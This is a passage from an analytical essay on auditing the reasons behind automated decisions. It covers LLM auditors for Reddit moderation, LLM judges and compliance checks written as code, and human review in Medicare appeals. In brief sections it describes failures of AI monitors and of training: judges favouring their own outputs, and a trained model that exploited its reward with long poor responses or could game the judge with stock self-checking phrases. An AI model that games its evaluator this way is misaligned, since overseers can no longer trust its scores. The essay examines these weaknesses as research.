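However, they appear to have fitted the weights to the auditor's own grades, counting levels 1 and 2 as a pass and level 3 as a failure. If so, *S* predicts how the auditor will grade a decision, not whether the grade is right. On decisions left out of the fitting, the average gap between *S* and the observed pass rate was only 0.04 to 0.06. This is respectable probability calibration, but because the pass rate also comes from the auditor, an auditor that consistently misread a rule could do just as well.

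When the auditor is sure that a decision is indefensible, *p* and *q* are both close to 1, and the formula gives an *S* of about 0.70. The reported averages fit this, at about 0.71 for decisions the auditor graded indefensible and 0.90 for the rest. Read as a probability, *S* would give decisions the auditor has rejected a 70 per cent chance of being defensible. An operator should therefore not quote it as one, though it can still help to rank cases for human review.

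Running the auditor repeatedly on the same case tests its stability more directly. O'Herlihy and Català selected 100 contested cases and ran the auditor 1,000 times on each, at four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Even at the lowest setting, the auditor graded 44 of the cases "indefensible" in 10 to 90 per cent of runs, so a single audit can pass or fail those decisions by chance.

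They attribute this instability mainly to vague rules. At every temperature, the cases they had classified as unstable beforehand varied about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much as the others. If random sampling were the main cause, they would have expected the difference to fade at higher temperatures. This is evidence against random sampling as the main cause, but it doesn't establish that vague rules are. A model that struggles with sarcasm, for example, would also be unstable on the same cases at every temperature, however clear the rule.

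### What the study found

O'Herlihy and Català ran the audit on more than 193,000 past moderation decisions, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the auditor. They chose this model partly for its low cost. They had not deployed the system, and none of the audited decisions affected real posts.

The main results come from two samples. The random sample reflects normal traffic across 398 communities, and the balanced sample contains more contested cases.

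| Measure | Random sample (26,902 decisions) | Balanced sample (19,899 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with moderators (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives judged defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

F1 combines the share of the model's removals that moderators also made with the share of moderators' removals that the model caught. A false negative is a post that the moderators removed and the model approved. On these figures, the written rules supported leaving the post up in about four in five false negatives. If that is right, retraining a model to raise F1 would mostly teach it to depart from the written rules in the ways moderators do.

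The gap of 46.6 points between F1 and the Defensibility Index overstates the difference, because F1 ignores posts that both the model and the moderators approved, while the Defensibility Index counts every decision. O'Herlihy and Català report 6,760 disagreements in the balanced sample, so the model and the moderators agreed on about 66 per cent of decisions. In that sample, the Defensibility Index is 33 points higher than F1 but 21 points higher than the agreement rate. Using the agreement rate instead of F1 would probably narrow the gap more in the random sample, which has fewer contested cases.

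A second difficulty is that the auditor will accept a wrong approval if it overlooks the rule that forbids the post. When a community's rules only forbid things, no rule authorises a post, so the auditor accepts the absence of a violation as sufficient reason to approve it. This is sensible for a forum, where people may generally post whatever the rules don't prohibit. But every false negative is an approval, so the finding that 80 per cent of false negatives were defensible depends on the auditor having rarely overlooked a relevant rule.

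The default is different in other areas of law. A Medicare approval needs support on every element, so silence on any element counts against approval. A benefits agency can therefore predict little about its own decisions from a high Defensibility Index on Reddit.

### Whether the auditor favours the decision model

The main objection to the study is that it is circular, because the Defensibility Index may measure only what the auditor model tends to accept. O'Herlihy and Català recognise the problem and offer four replies.

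They begin with the large gap between agreement and defensibility. They argue that if the auditor simply preferred the decision model's outputs, the index for that model's decisions would be low, but it is high. But a biased auditor would accept more of the model's output, which would raise the index, and would also judge more of the false negatives defensible. We should therefore expect high scores from a biased auditor as well as from a fair one.

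The study's design makes such a bias more likely. O'Herlihy and Català interpret their signal on the assumption that the two models are largely independent, and they warn that a shared underlying model would inflate the signal. Yet they state in an appendix that they used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for both roles on the balanced sample. They leave a test with a different auditor to future work.

This kind of bias persists even when models judge against a written rule. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge outputs against criteria that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its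 own failed outputs as those of unrelated models, while a few judges showed no bias. Majority votes among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Hiding which model wrote an answer helps even less. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. A rationale audit should therefore use an auditor from a different model family rather than rely on removing the decision model's name from the file.

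An auditor can also be too lenient towards everyone. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to check feedback that language models had written on students' faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues express the share that a judge passes as:

$$\text{share passed} = g\,t + (1-g)(1-r)$$

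Here *g* is the true share of valid items, *t* is the rate at which the judge accepts valid items, and *r* is the rate at which it rejects invalid ones. If *t* were 0.96 and *r* were 0.25, a Defensibility Index of 92.3 per cent would mean that *g* was about 82 per cent. This is only an illustration, because checking feedback on code is a different task. The Reddit auditor did much better on crude errors. With the help of a text-matching check, it caught 115 of 123 decisions that O'Herlihy and Català had deliberately reversed.

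Their other replies are better. In a survey, 121 people rated the defensibility of 30 cases without help from the auditor, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's signal. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores put the cases in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.) This is good evidence that people recognise roughly the same quality the auditor is grading. With only 30 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. Because rank correlation measures only order, an auditor that passed far too many decisions could still score well on it.

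O'Herlihy and Català also point out that the auditor judged fewer cases ambiguous when they gave it more detailed versions of one community's rules. An auditor that ignored the rules and simply agreed with the decision model's answers would not have responded to the added detail. The result suggests that the auditor uses the text, although it could still be lenient.

The remaining reply is that cases marked as ambiguous also have more variable signals, which O'Herlihy and Català describe as agreement between different instruments. But both instruments use the same model's response. The signal includes the probability of the "yes" that marks a case as ambiguous, so some agreement is built in.

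A more convincing test would have people who know the rules grade several hundred decisions without seeing the auditor's grades. The most useful measure would be how often the auditor passes a decision that these people reject. Thirty cases are too few to estimate that rate, especially if only two or three of them are indefensible.

### The deployment gate

O'Herlihy and Català propose using the two indices to decide where a platform may enforce decisions automatically. Their "Governance Gate" allows this for a community if it has at least 25 audited decisions, a Defensibility Index of at least 0.90 and an Ambiguity Index of at most 0.15. Human moderators handle decisions in the other communities. The random sample as a whole would fail this test because its Ambiguity Index is 0.183.

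In a simulation on 270 communities, the gate allowed automatic enforcement for 78.6 per cent of decisions. The ambiguity threshold accounted for most of the gate's effect, since raising the minimum Defensibility Index from 0.85 to 0.90 excluded no further communities. O'Herlihy and Català report that the share of indefensible decisions fell from 5.66 to 2.72 per cent, and describe this as a 64.9 per cent reduction in risk.

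A fall from 5.66 to 2.72 per cent is a reduction of about 52 per cent. The larger figure seems to come from counting every decision sent to a human as risk removed. For each gate setting tested, the reported reduction matches the result of multiplying the indefensible rate by the share of decisions automated, then comparing the product with a starting rate of about 6.1 per cent. That calculation assumes that human moderators never make an indefensible decision. O'Herlihy and Català themselves note that the gate doesn't directly lower the rate across the whole platform.

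Even the 52 per cent reduction is partly a product of the method, because the gate selects communities in which the auditor found few indefensible decisions, and the reduction is measured using the same auditor's findings. O'Herlihy and Català appear to have chosen the thresholds and measured the reduction on the same data. A platform could test the gate properly by selecting communities based on one month's decisions and having people check a sample from the next month.

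### A judge for modern slavery statements

If a model can check a rationale against a rule, its findings might also be useful for training a decision model to write better rationales. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging by the Rules*, using the statements that companies must publish under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. Their decision model reads a sentence from a statement and decides whether it meets a particular reporting criterion. Their auditor model, the Compliance Alignment Judge (CA-Judge), scores the rationale for that decision.

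For each of nine criteria, the judge uses "key rules" that explain in plain language what counts and what doesn't. Experts wrote these rules for an earlier dataset, *AIMS.au* (2025). For example, the criterion on approval requires a company's principal governing body, such as its board, to approve the statement. The key rules add that the board may not delegate this to a committee, and that "considered by the board" is not clear enough. If several companies publish a joint statement, approval can come from each company's board or from the board of a parent that controls them. If neither is practicable, approval from one company's board is enough, with an explanation.

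The judge gives each rationale a single score from 0 to 1, based on its accuracy, clarity, fidelity to the key rules, consistency, use of evidence and signs of self-checking. The full prompt, in the extended version by Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2025), includes the key rules, the rationale and the answer, but not the company's sentence. The judge can therefore detect that a rationale skips a rule, but it cannot check whether the rationale describes the company's sentence correctly. A full rationale audit would also need to compare the rationale with the case file.

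During training, the decision model writes four responses to each sentence. Each response gets a reward with four equally weighted parts: two for correct formatting, one for the right answer and one for the judge's score. The training method compares the four responses and makes the model more likely to write responses like those with higher rewards.

Xu and colleagues then measured how well the answers matched human labels, using F1 averaged over the nine criteria:

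| Model | Australia | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with worked examples | 0.617 | 0.573 | 0.614 |
| Small model trained without the judge | 0.559 | 0.560 | 0.589 |
| Small model trained with the judge | 0.639 | 0.620 | 0.617 |

Because the labels come from people, these results avoid the circularity in the Reddit study. On the Australian statements, the model trained with the judge beat the one trained without it on all nine criteria. But according to the extended version, the model without the judge trained for up to 2,000 steps, and the other model continued from there for another 5,000. The extra training could explain some or all of the improvement.

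The British and Canadian tests also don't measure whether the model can apply those countries' laws. The test sets come from *AIMSCheck* (2025), which contains 50 statements from each country, labelled under the Australian guidelines. The results show only that the model can handle statements from other countries.

The judge gave the trained model's rationales an average score of 0.74, against 0.53 for GPT-4o's. This is weak evidence of quality, since the model was trained to score well with the same judge. The judge's prompt also caps the score at 0.7 unless the rationale shows self-checking, and it gives "Wait, let me check" as an example of suitable wording. A model could raise its score by using such phrases without checking anything. In early training runs, Xu and colleagues saw their model exploit other parts of the reward by producing extremely long, poor responses. They fixed this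 by limiting how far training could move the model from its starting point.

Five volunteers, two of whom knew the field, also compared rationales from the trained model and GPT-4o on 54 sentences. They preferred the trained model's rationales in 200 of 270 votes. Xu and colleagues call the agreement between the volunteers and the judge strong because both favoured the same model on seven of the nine criteria. But the judge favoured the trained model on all nine, so a judge that always picked that model would have matched the volunteers equally well.

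In one of the paper's examples, the judge's criticism is doubtful. According to a statement from a group of bus companies, the boards of all three reporting companies had approved the statement. The decision model classified it as meeting the approval criterion, but the human label was "no". The judge gave the rationale 0.5, partly because the rationale did not discuss approval by a parent company or by a single board. Under the key rules, however, approval by each company's board is enough, and the other options matter only when that approval is missing. The human label may be "no" simply because, in the extended version, the sentence to classify from this group's statement is only the fragment "The Board of".

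Xu and colleagues want a human reviewer to read every rationale and make the final decision, which is a more cautious use of the auditor than the Reddit gate. In a case like this one, the reviewer would also have to check the judge's objection against the key rules.

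## The view that fixed checks should replace the model's judgement where they can

A short program could not have made the judge's doubtful criticism of the bus companies' statement. The key rules list alternative ways to approve a joint statement, and a programmer would join them with "or". If the first is true, the whole test is true, and the code would not lower a rationale's score for leaving out the others.

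Some researchers want to use fixed checks as widely as possible. A language model would only convert text into structured data, such as dates and yes-or-no answers, and ordinary code would reach the verdict.

There is a strong case for using fixed checks where possible. Code always gives the same result for the same input, whereas the Reddit auditor often contradicted itself on contested cases. A lawyer can also read the program for a provision before anyone uses it, and a person who loses a case can see which condition they failed. When a result is wrong, the error is either in how the rule was coded or in the data about the case, and correcting the code corrects every later case.

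Code also checks provisions that a model may overlook because the case description emphasises something else. Kim and colleagues describe a Korean case written up as a data breach. GPT-5 focused on the security failures and missed that the organisation had also processed resident registration numbers without the legal exception this requires. A program that checks every article would test for that violation however the case was written up.

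### From a regulation to a decision tree

The system that Kim and colleagues built, Code-as-Auditor, works in two phases. The first happens once for each regulation. GPT-5 rewrites every provision as code with three parts: a condition for when the provision applies, a condition for complying with it, and any effect on other provisions. Exceptions use the third part, so the code for Article 15(3) of the Korean Act can switch off the consent requirement in Article 15(1). A simplified version of Article 26(2), on outsourcing, would look like this:

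```
applies  = is_controller and outsourced_processing
complies = disclosed_contractors and accessible_at_any_time
violated = applies and not complies
```

Each variable has a plain-language question, and these questions make up a checklist. Provisions can share variables, so the system needs to establish only once, for example, whether an organisation is a data controller.

Language models often make mistakes when they turn law into code, so the system includes a self-verification loop. A verifier prompt scores each draft from 0 to 5 on five criteria:

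- whether every new variable is necessary
- whether every question is concrete enough for a yes or no
- whether the code respects the hierarchy of the regulation
- whether its logic matches the article, including exceptions and missing information
- whether the code is valid

The generator uses the scores and comments to revise the draft for up to ten rounds, and the system keeps the highest-scoring version.

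In the second phase, which is repeated for each case, a model rewrites the checklist questions to fit the facts, splitting each into who, what, when and where. Kim and colleagues take this division from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held that a norm is valid only for certain people, actions, times and places. In the case of the 170 million facial images, the question about access "at any time" becomes, in part, whether the agency had disclosed the outsourcing in June 2020. The model answers each question "True", "False" or "None", where "None" means the file contains no answer.

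The code then works through the regulation as a decision tree. It checks a provision's subsections only if the provision applies, and reports a violation wherever a provision applies and the organisation has not complied. The answer for June 2020 is "False", so the code finds the violation that the language model missed.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on three laws, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to answer the questions. The Korean test used 406 real decisions by the country's privacy regulator. The scores below are F1 scores, here calculated from violations rather than removals.

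| Method | EU AI Act | EU data protection law | Korean Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Best rival method on each law | 87.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

Code-as-Auditor's lead is widest on the Korean Act, whose articles refer to one another most often. It found 80 per cent of the violations there with an F1 of 55.3, which implies that only about 42 per cent of the violations it reported were real. The same calculation gives about 18 per cent for direct prompting. The code is a large improvement, but a regulator that acted on its reports without checking them would wrongly accuse many organisations.

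With the code, the small model's accuracy rose from 45 to 92 per cent on a test of US telemarketing rules and from 40 to 83 per cent on a test of US federal tax law. GPT-5 alone scored 91 and 79 per cent. So once a large model has written the code, a much cheaper model can apply it about as accurately as the large model would decide the cases itself.

Although a finished program gives the same answer each time, the results of Code-as-Auditor varied more between trials than those of direct prompting. Over three trials on the Korean cases, the standard deviation of F1 was 3.6 points for Code-as-Auditor and 0.6 for direct prompting. The variation must come from the steps that a model still performs, but an operator can at least trace it to particular questions.

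The loop also needs the right number of rounds. Without the loop, the generated code did not run for any of the three laws. With 14 rounds instead of ten, F1 fell by 12.7 points on EU data protection law and 16.3 on the Korean Act, which Kim and colleagues attribute to overly deductive reasoning that drifts away from real cases. They chose ten rounds after seeing these results, so the headline scores may be slightly inflated.

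Despite its name, Code-as-Auditor decides cases without reading a decision model's rationale. An operator could use it to audit a rationale by running the same code twice, once with the answers given in the rationale and once with answers taken from the file. The reasoning fails if the rationale's answers do not produce the decision, and the rationale has a fact wrong if the two sets of answers differ.

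This would require changing one default, so that an audit counts a required element missing from the rationale as a gap. Kim and colleagues treat "None" as not proving a violation, because a regulator normally has to prove its case. The mistaken Korean rationale never mentioned June 2020, so the answer to that question would be "None", and under their default the code would accept the agency as compliant.

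### Checking the form of the reasoning

Code can also check a rationale without containing the rule itself. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write its reasoning as a series of named steps, each with its inputs and outputs. The steps look like Python code, but no computer runs them. Because the names are fixed, a short query can search the steps for gaps.

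They tested this on medical calculations, in which the model reads a note about a patient and applies a formula or a set of rules. Suppose the model lists seven rules and then evaluates six. Comparing the two numbers reveals the omission, which a reader of fluent prose could easily miss. These are some of their results for the rule-based calculations:

| Check | Cases that failed | Accuracy after failing | Accuracy after passing |
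|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| One data-extraction step for each rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rule results added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |

The checks clearly pick out weak reasoning, although difficult cases may cause both the skipped steps and the wrong answers. Passing is much less informative, because more than half of the answers that passed were wrong. A query that counts the evaluation steps cannot establish that the model evaluated each rule correctly.

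On the formula-based calculations, 49 per cent of cases failed a check for exact arithmetic, yet their answers were as accurate as those in the other cases. The benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance, so small arithmetic errors did not affect accuracy. Even a perfectly reliable fixed check can report defects that don't matter, which is a reason to test each check on cases with known answers.

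Leng and colleagues also tried a "typicality audit", which flags unusual sequences of steps without hand-written checks. On the rule-based calculations, their own model was 57 per cent accurate on the most typical third of cases and 32 per cent accurate on the least typical third, under the simplest statistical model they tried. Claude Sonnet 3.5 showed the reverse pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. Regardless of these results, typicality seems a poor basis for auditing legal reasons, since an unusual case may well need unusual reasoning.

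Fixed checks require the decision model to write in the right format. The format does not seem to reduce accuracy, since the model trained on it got 43 per cent of the rule-based calculations right, against 38 per cent for a similar model that reasoned in ordinary prose. An operator who controls the decision model could therefore require the format, but anyone auditing existing prose rationales has to extract the structure first.

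### Extract the claims, then check them

In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models decide cases under written rules, such as whether a contract supports a given statement or whether a basketball transaction complies with the league's rules. They collected 86,784 decisions with the reasoning behind them.

In one of their examples, two rationales reach the correct answer, which is to reject a claim. The first relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused the delay. The second accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy does not cover it. Scoring only the answers would rate the two equally.

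To tell them apart, the method separates reading from checking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reads the case, a description of each condition and the reasoning, and extracts what the reasoning explicitly claims. It must leave gaps and errors as they are. It does not see the correct findings or the separately reported decision, because a model that knew where the argument should end might fill in the missing steps. (If the reasoning itself states a decision, the extractor does see that.)

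A fixed program then compares the extracted claims with a reference, which records the findings, support and logic that the case requires:

| Check | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Rule use | Each finding relies on the provisions that govern it |
| Conditions | The rationale makes every required finding, and each matches the reference |
| Evidence | The case material supports each finding |
| Aggregation | The findings combine as the rule prescribes and lead to the decision |
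| Outcome | The decision is correct |

A rationale is complete only if it passes all five checks against the same reference, so it can fail even if every sentence in it is true.

On average, 40.2 per cent of the correct answers had incomplete rationales. Among these, 45 per cent failed the check on rule use, 42 per cent the check on aggregation, 34 per cent the check on evidence and 32 per cent the check on conditions. More than a third failed at least two checks. Without the aggregation check, the average was still 35.7 per cent, so the result was not mainly due to models leaving out a closing summary. Putting the relevant passages in longer stretches of their original documents lowered completeness by about seven points on average, which matters for audits because real case files are rarely short.

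The 40.2 per cent figure does not measure how often decisions were legally defective, because the checks require every listed ground even when fewer would justify the decision, and the models' instructions did not always ask them to be exhaustive. In the Medicare example, a sound denial based on a single failed element could count as incomplete. Two older DeepSeek models, with 77 and 49 per cent, also raise the average, and the other four average about 29 per cent.

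Reviewers who had the reference checked 360 of the program's labels and agreed with 84.2 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. Most of the errors were complete rationales labelled incomplete. Reviewers agreed with 93 per cent of the program's "complete" labels, but it gave that label to only 79 per cent of the rationales they considered complete. These figures imply that about a quarter of its "incomplete" labels were wrong, which suggests that the true share of incomplete rationales was somewhat lower than reported.

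### Whether a model can find the gaps without the reference

Zhao, Xu and colleagues then tested seventeen existing evaluators, most of them language models acting as judges. They gave each evaluator the cases and rationales but not the reference, and used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well its scores separated complete rationales from incomplete ones.

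AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen complete rationale gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_c > s_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_c = s_i)$$

Here *s* with subscript *c* is the score of the complete rationale and *s* with subscript *i* that of the incomplete one. Suppose an evaluator gives two complete rationales 0.9 and 0.6, and two incomplete ones 0.7 and 0.3. If each complete rationale is paired with each incomplete one, the complete one scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75 per cent. Random scores give 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so an evaluator with a high AUROC can still pass far too many rationales if its pass mark is too low.

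| Evaluator | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.19% | 53.44% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the best existing evaluator on correct answers | 68.49% | 57.69% |
| Model trained to recognise correct answers | 72.99% | 58.87% |
| Model trained to recognise complete rationales | 79.93% | 69.24% |

The first column overstates how useful the evaluators are. A wrong answer always counts as incomplete, so an evaluator can score well there by recognising wrong answers. When every answer is correct, the existing evaluators do little better than guessing.

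The model that Zhao, Xu and colleagues trained on their own completeness labels is clearly better. But at its chosen pass mark, it detected only 34 per cent of the incomplete rationales behind correct answers, while accepting 84 per cent of the complete ones. It would be useful for deciding which rationales a person should read first, but it could not certify that a rationale has no gaps.

The judges may also have scored poorly because their instructions allowed harmless omissions and the labels did not. A judge could follow its instructions perfectly and still disagree with the labels.

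The results for GPT-5.6 Sol support fixed checks less strongly than they first appear to. As a judge, the model barely beat chance on correct answers, but when it only extracted claims and a program checked them, people agreed with most of the labels. Only the program had the reference, so measuring how much the code itself contributed would require giving the judge the reference too.

### Following the rules without explaining them

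*LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divided the work differently. Five models each traded cryptocurrencies and American shares in a simulated account at live prices for about 30 days. They had to obey hard limits, such as holding no more than 15 per cent of the account in any one asset, and respect softer preferences, such as keeping 5 to 15 per cent in cash. Before trading, they had to list every rule they had checked, state whether they had complied, and explain how they had resolved any conflicts.

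A program checks the trades. An auditor model then receives the rules, the state of the account, the program's findings and the trading model's explanation. Its prompt calls the findings "objective ground truth", so the auditor doesn't have to work out whether a trade broke a limit. The auditor grades from 1 to 10 how well the explanation identifies the relevant rules, and gives a second grade for how well the explanation handles conflicts between those rules.

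| Model | Rules followed in trades | Quality of stated rule-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.872 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.623 |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.612 | 0.511 |

The two columns use different scales, so the rankings are more informative than the gaps between the numbers. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked second for following the rules and fourth for explaining how it had done so. It traded often, which kept figures such as its cash ratio within the permitted range, but many of its decisions did little to check the rules explicitly, and some relied on incorrect figures for its own holdings. The program checked only the trades, which were mostly compliant despite the poor reasons given for them.

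GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max mostly had a different problem. GPT-5.4 broke the 15 per cent limit 31 times per 100 decisions, and Qwen3-Max broke it 36 times. The traces suggest that they usually miscalculated how large a holding would be after the trade, rather than overlooking the rule. Code is well suited to catching that kind of mistake, and the operator could have prevented it by running the same calculation before each trade.

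Zhao, Fu and colleagues repeated the audit with two other auditor models. All three auditors ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 fourth and Qwen3-Max last, but their absolute scores differed. Gemini-3.1-Pro, for example, scored 0.88 with one auditor and 0.65 with another. An operator who switches auditor models therefore cannot keep the same pass mark.

### Where interpretation comes back in

Turning a regulation into code means interpreting it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their loop can show that the code is a well-formed procedure, but not that it preserves the law's meaning. The verifier is a language model too, so it may misread the law in the same way as the generator and accept the error.

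The code for the Korean case contains such an interpretation. It checks whether the agency had disclosed the outsourcing in June 2020, which assumes that the duty to disclose begins as soon as the outsourcing does. This hardly matters when the gap is sixteen months, but if an agency published its notice after three days, the program would report a violation where a regulator might not.

Even rules written for a machine can be unclear. One preference in LiveMACE discourages trades smaller than 10 per cent of the account, then makes an exception for rebalancing trades below "the 1% threshold". Whoever wrote the checking program had to choose between these figures or reconcile them, and the auditor model then received the result as ground truth.

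Code makes the chosen interpretation visible, so a lawyer can find and challenge it. But if nobody does, any mistake in it affects every case, whereas a language model's misreadings may vary. Someone who understands the regulation should therefore approve the code before anyone uses it and again after each amendment.

Extraction errors can also make correct code return the wrong verdict. If a model reads each of six elements correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read all six correctly only about 74 per cent of the time. Only some of these errors will change the verdict. Kim and colleagues also note that "None" can mean that the file lacks the information or that the model missed the relevant passage. They suggest giving reviewers the list of unanswered questions, which is much quicker to check than the whole file.

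A live case has no reference rationale, and this is the hardest limit on fixed checks to remove. Zhao, Xu and colleagues could check a finding against the right one because existing datasets supplied the answers. In a new case, code that contains the rule can still check whether a rationale addresses every element and combines its findings correctly, because these requirements are the same in every case. But the right finding on a disputed element depends on the case, and someone has to work it out from the file. The auditor then either decides the element itself or, under a lenient standard of review, judges whether the decision model's finding was reasonable.

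### The Medicare example

For the man with Parkinson's disease, the work could divide like this:

| Condition | What the model extracts | What code can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay and timely admission | Dates of both stays | Everything |
| Physician's order | Type and date of each document | Whether an order exists |
| Daily need | Session dates, and whether therapy is available every day | Whether the sessions are frequent enough |
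| Need for skilled personnel | The stated reason and the notes on each side | Whether the rule forbids relying on that reason alone |
| Only a nursing facility is practical | Any alternatives in the file | Very little |

Code would return "None" for daily need, because the file does not say whether therapy is available every day.

A fixed check could also catch the error in the original denial. If the model labels "will not improve" as a claim about restoration potential, one line of code can reject any denial that has no other ground, as section 409.32(c) requires. The check depends entirely on the label, so a denial that refuses care as "maintenance only" would pass unless the model gave that phrase the same label.

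The revised rationale, that an aide can supervise the exercises, would pass this check. The code could confirm that the rationale mentions the therapist's note and the two sessions with the aide, but a model or a person would still have to weigh one against the other.

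## The view that only human reviewers can settle compliance

People who think only human reviewers can settle compliance start from the fact that an auditor model has only the text someone gives it. In the Parkinson's case, a human reviewer who doubted the therapist's note could call her.

Regulators often have legal powers to find out more. Under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a data protection authority can obtain access to the personal data an organisation holds, enter its premises and order it to provide information. In the Korean case of the 170 million facial images, a regulator with such powers could ask staff whether the agency had announced the outsourcing anywhere before October 2021. An auditor model could report only that the file contained no earlier notice.

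A person on site may also discover what the file omits. An auditor model can spot some omissions by checking the file against the rule. For example, it could notice that the Medicare file didn't say whether therapy was available every day. But suppose the patient nearly fell on day 14, the therapist wrote a note about it, and nobody put the note in the file. Nothing in the other documents would suggest that the note exists, but a conversation with the therapist probably would. The problem is worse because the organisation under audit usually assembles the file.

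Regulators also have the authority to interpret unclear rules. If a company publishes a required notice three days late, a regulator can decide that this is close enough to comply. Other companies can then plan around that decision, and a court can correct it. An auditor model might reach the same answer, but its answer would not be legally binding.

Finally, a person can be held accountable for the result. The Code of Federal Regulations requires each private insurer that provides Medicare benefits through Medicare Advantage plans to employ a medical director who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of its decisions on medical necessity. The director must be a licensed physician and so could lose that licence.

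Better models would weaken some of these arguments more than others. An auditor model that could request records and send questions to staff would close part of the gap in evidence. But however accurate it became, it could not make binding decisions unless lawmakers gave it that authority. The case for human reviewers is therefore stronger when it rests on their authority to decide than on their ability to notice more.

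### What a Medicare appeal can examine

Suppose the man with Parkinson's disease belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan. He stays in the nursing facility at his own expense after day 15, asks the plan to pay, and receives a refusal with the original rationale, that he will not improve. According to *Appeals in Medicare health plans*, on the government's Medicare website, he has 65 days to appeal and up to five levels of appeal. These are the first three:

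| Stage | Who decides | What they can use beyond the original file |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration by the plan | A physician who took no part in the first decision | New records and letters, including any the plan requests |
| Independent review entity | A company under contract to CMS, with its own doctors | Further evidence, and documents that fill gaps in the file |
| Administrative law judge | A judge from the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals | Testimony |

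The reconsideration is still an internal review, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations* requires someone new to conduct it. If the dispute concerns medical necessity, that person must be a physician with expertise suited to the service, though not necessarily in the same specialty as the patient's own doctor. The plan has 60 days to decide a payment dispute. If it misses the deadline, the regulation treats this as a refusal and the case moves to the next stage. During the reconsideration, the therapist could write a letter saying whether she still thought an aide would be unsafe.

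If the plan upholds any part of its refusal, it must send the file to the independent review entity without waiting for the patient to ask. CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* lists C2C Innovative Solutions as this entity since 1 May 2026. The entity can take up to 14 extra days to deal with deficiencies in the file. Its doctors assess medical necessity for themselves, as HHS's *Level 2 Appeals* explains. The patient also has a right to a copy of the file, according to C2C's *Medicare Appeals and Your Rights*. This is a good safeguard against omissions, because a patient who remembers nearly falling can see that the file doesn't mention it.

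If the review entity also refuses, the patient can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge if at least $200 is at stake (the 2026 threshold). The plan cannot, according to CMS's *Hearing by an Administrative Law Judge (ALJ)*. Hearings usually take place by telephone or video. The patient could describe what happens when he stands up, and the judge could ask whether the facility offered therapy at weekends and whether he could have managed at home. Those questions cover the two elements that the auditor could not determine from the file.

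However, the first two stages are mainly reviews of documents, and the third can be too. A patient may ask for a decision without a hearing, and a judge or an attorney then works from the record alone. In such cases, the reviewer's advantage over an auditor model is much smaller. The judge can still insist on a hearing if the record seems inadequate, an option a text audit lacks. Further appeals go to the Medicare Appeals Council and, for disputes worth at least $1,960, to a federal district court.

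In an appeal, the judge also reviews the facts independently and decides whether the plan must pay, which is different from auditing the plan's rationale. A judge who rejected the argument about improvement could still rule against the patient because an aide could have supervised his exercises. The appeal can therefore settle what the patient is owed without showing whether the plan's decision model gives sound reasons to other patients.

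### Where the law requires a person

Medicare Advantage plans need a human reviewer even before an appeal. Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), which FindLaw reproduces, a physician or another suitable health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The reviewer must have relevant expertise and a current licence. The requirement covers partial denials but not approvals, and as worded it does not cover denials on purely formal grounds, such as the lack of a three-day hospital stay. The section does not specify how the reviewer should work, so a plan could let a decision model draft the denial and an auditor model check it, as long as a qualified person then reviewed the decision.

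Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. An auditor model does not satisfy this requirement, because a model's decision is still automated even if another model has checked it.

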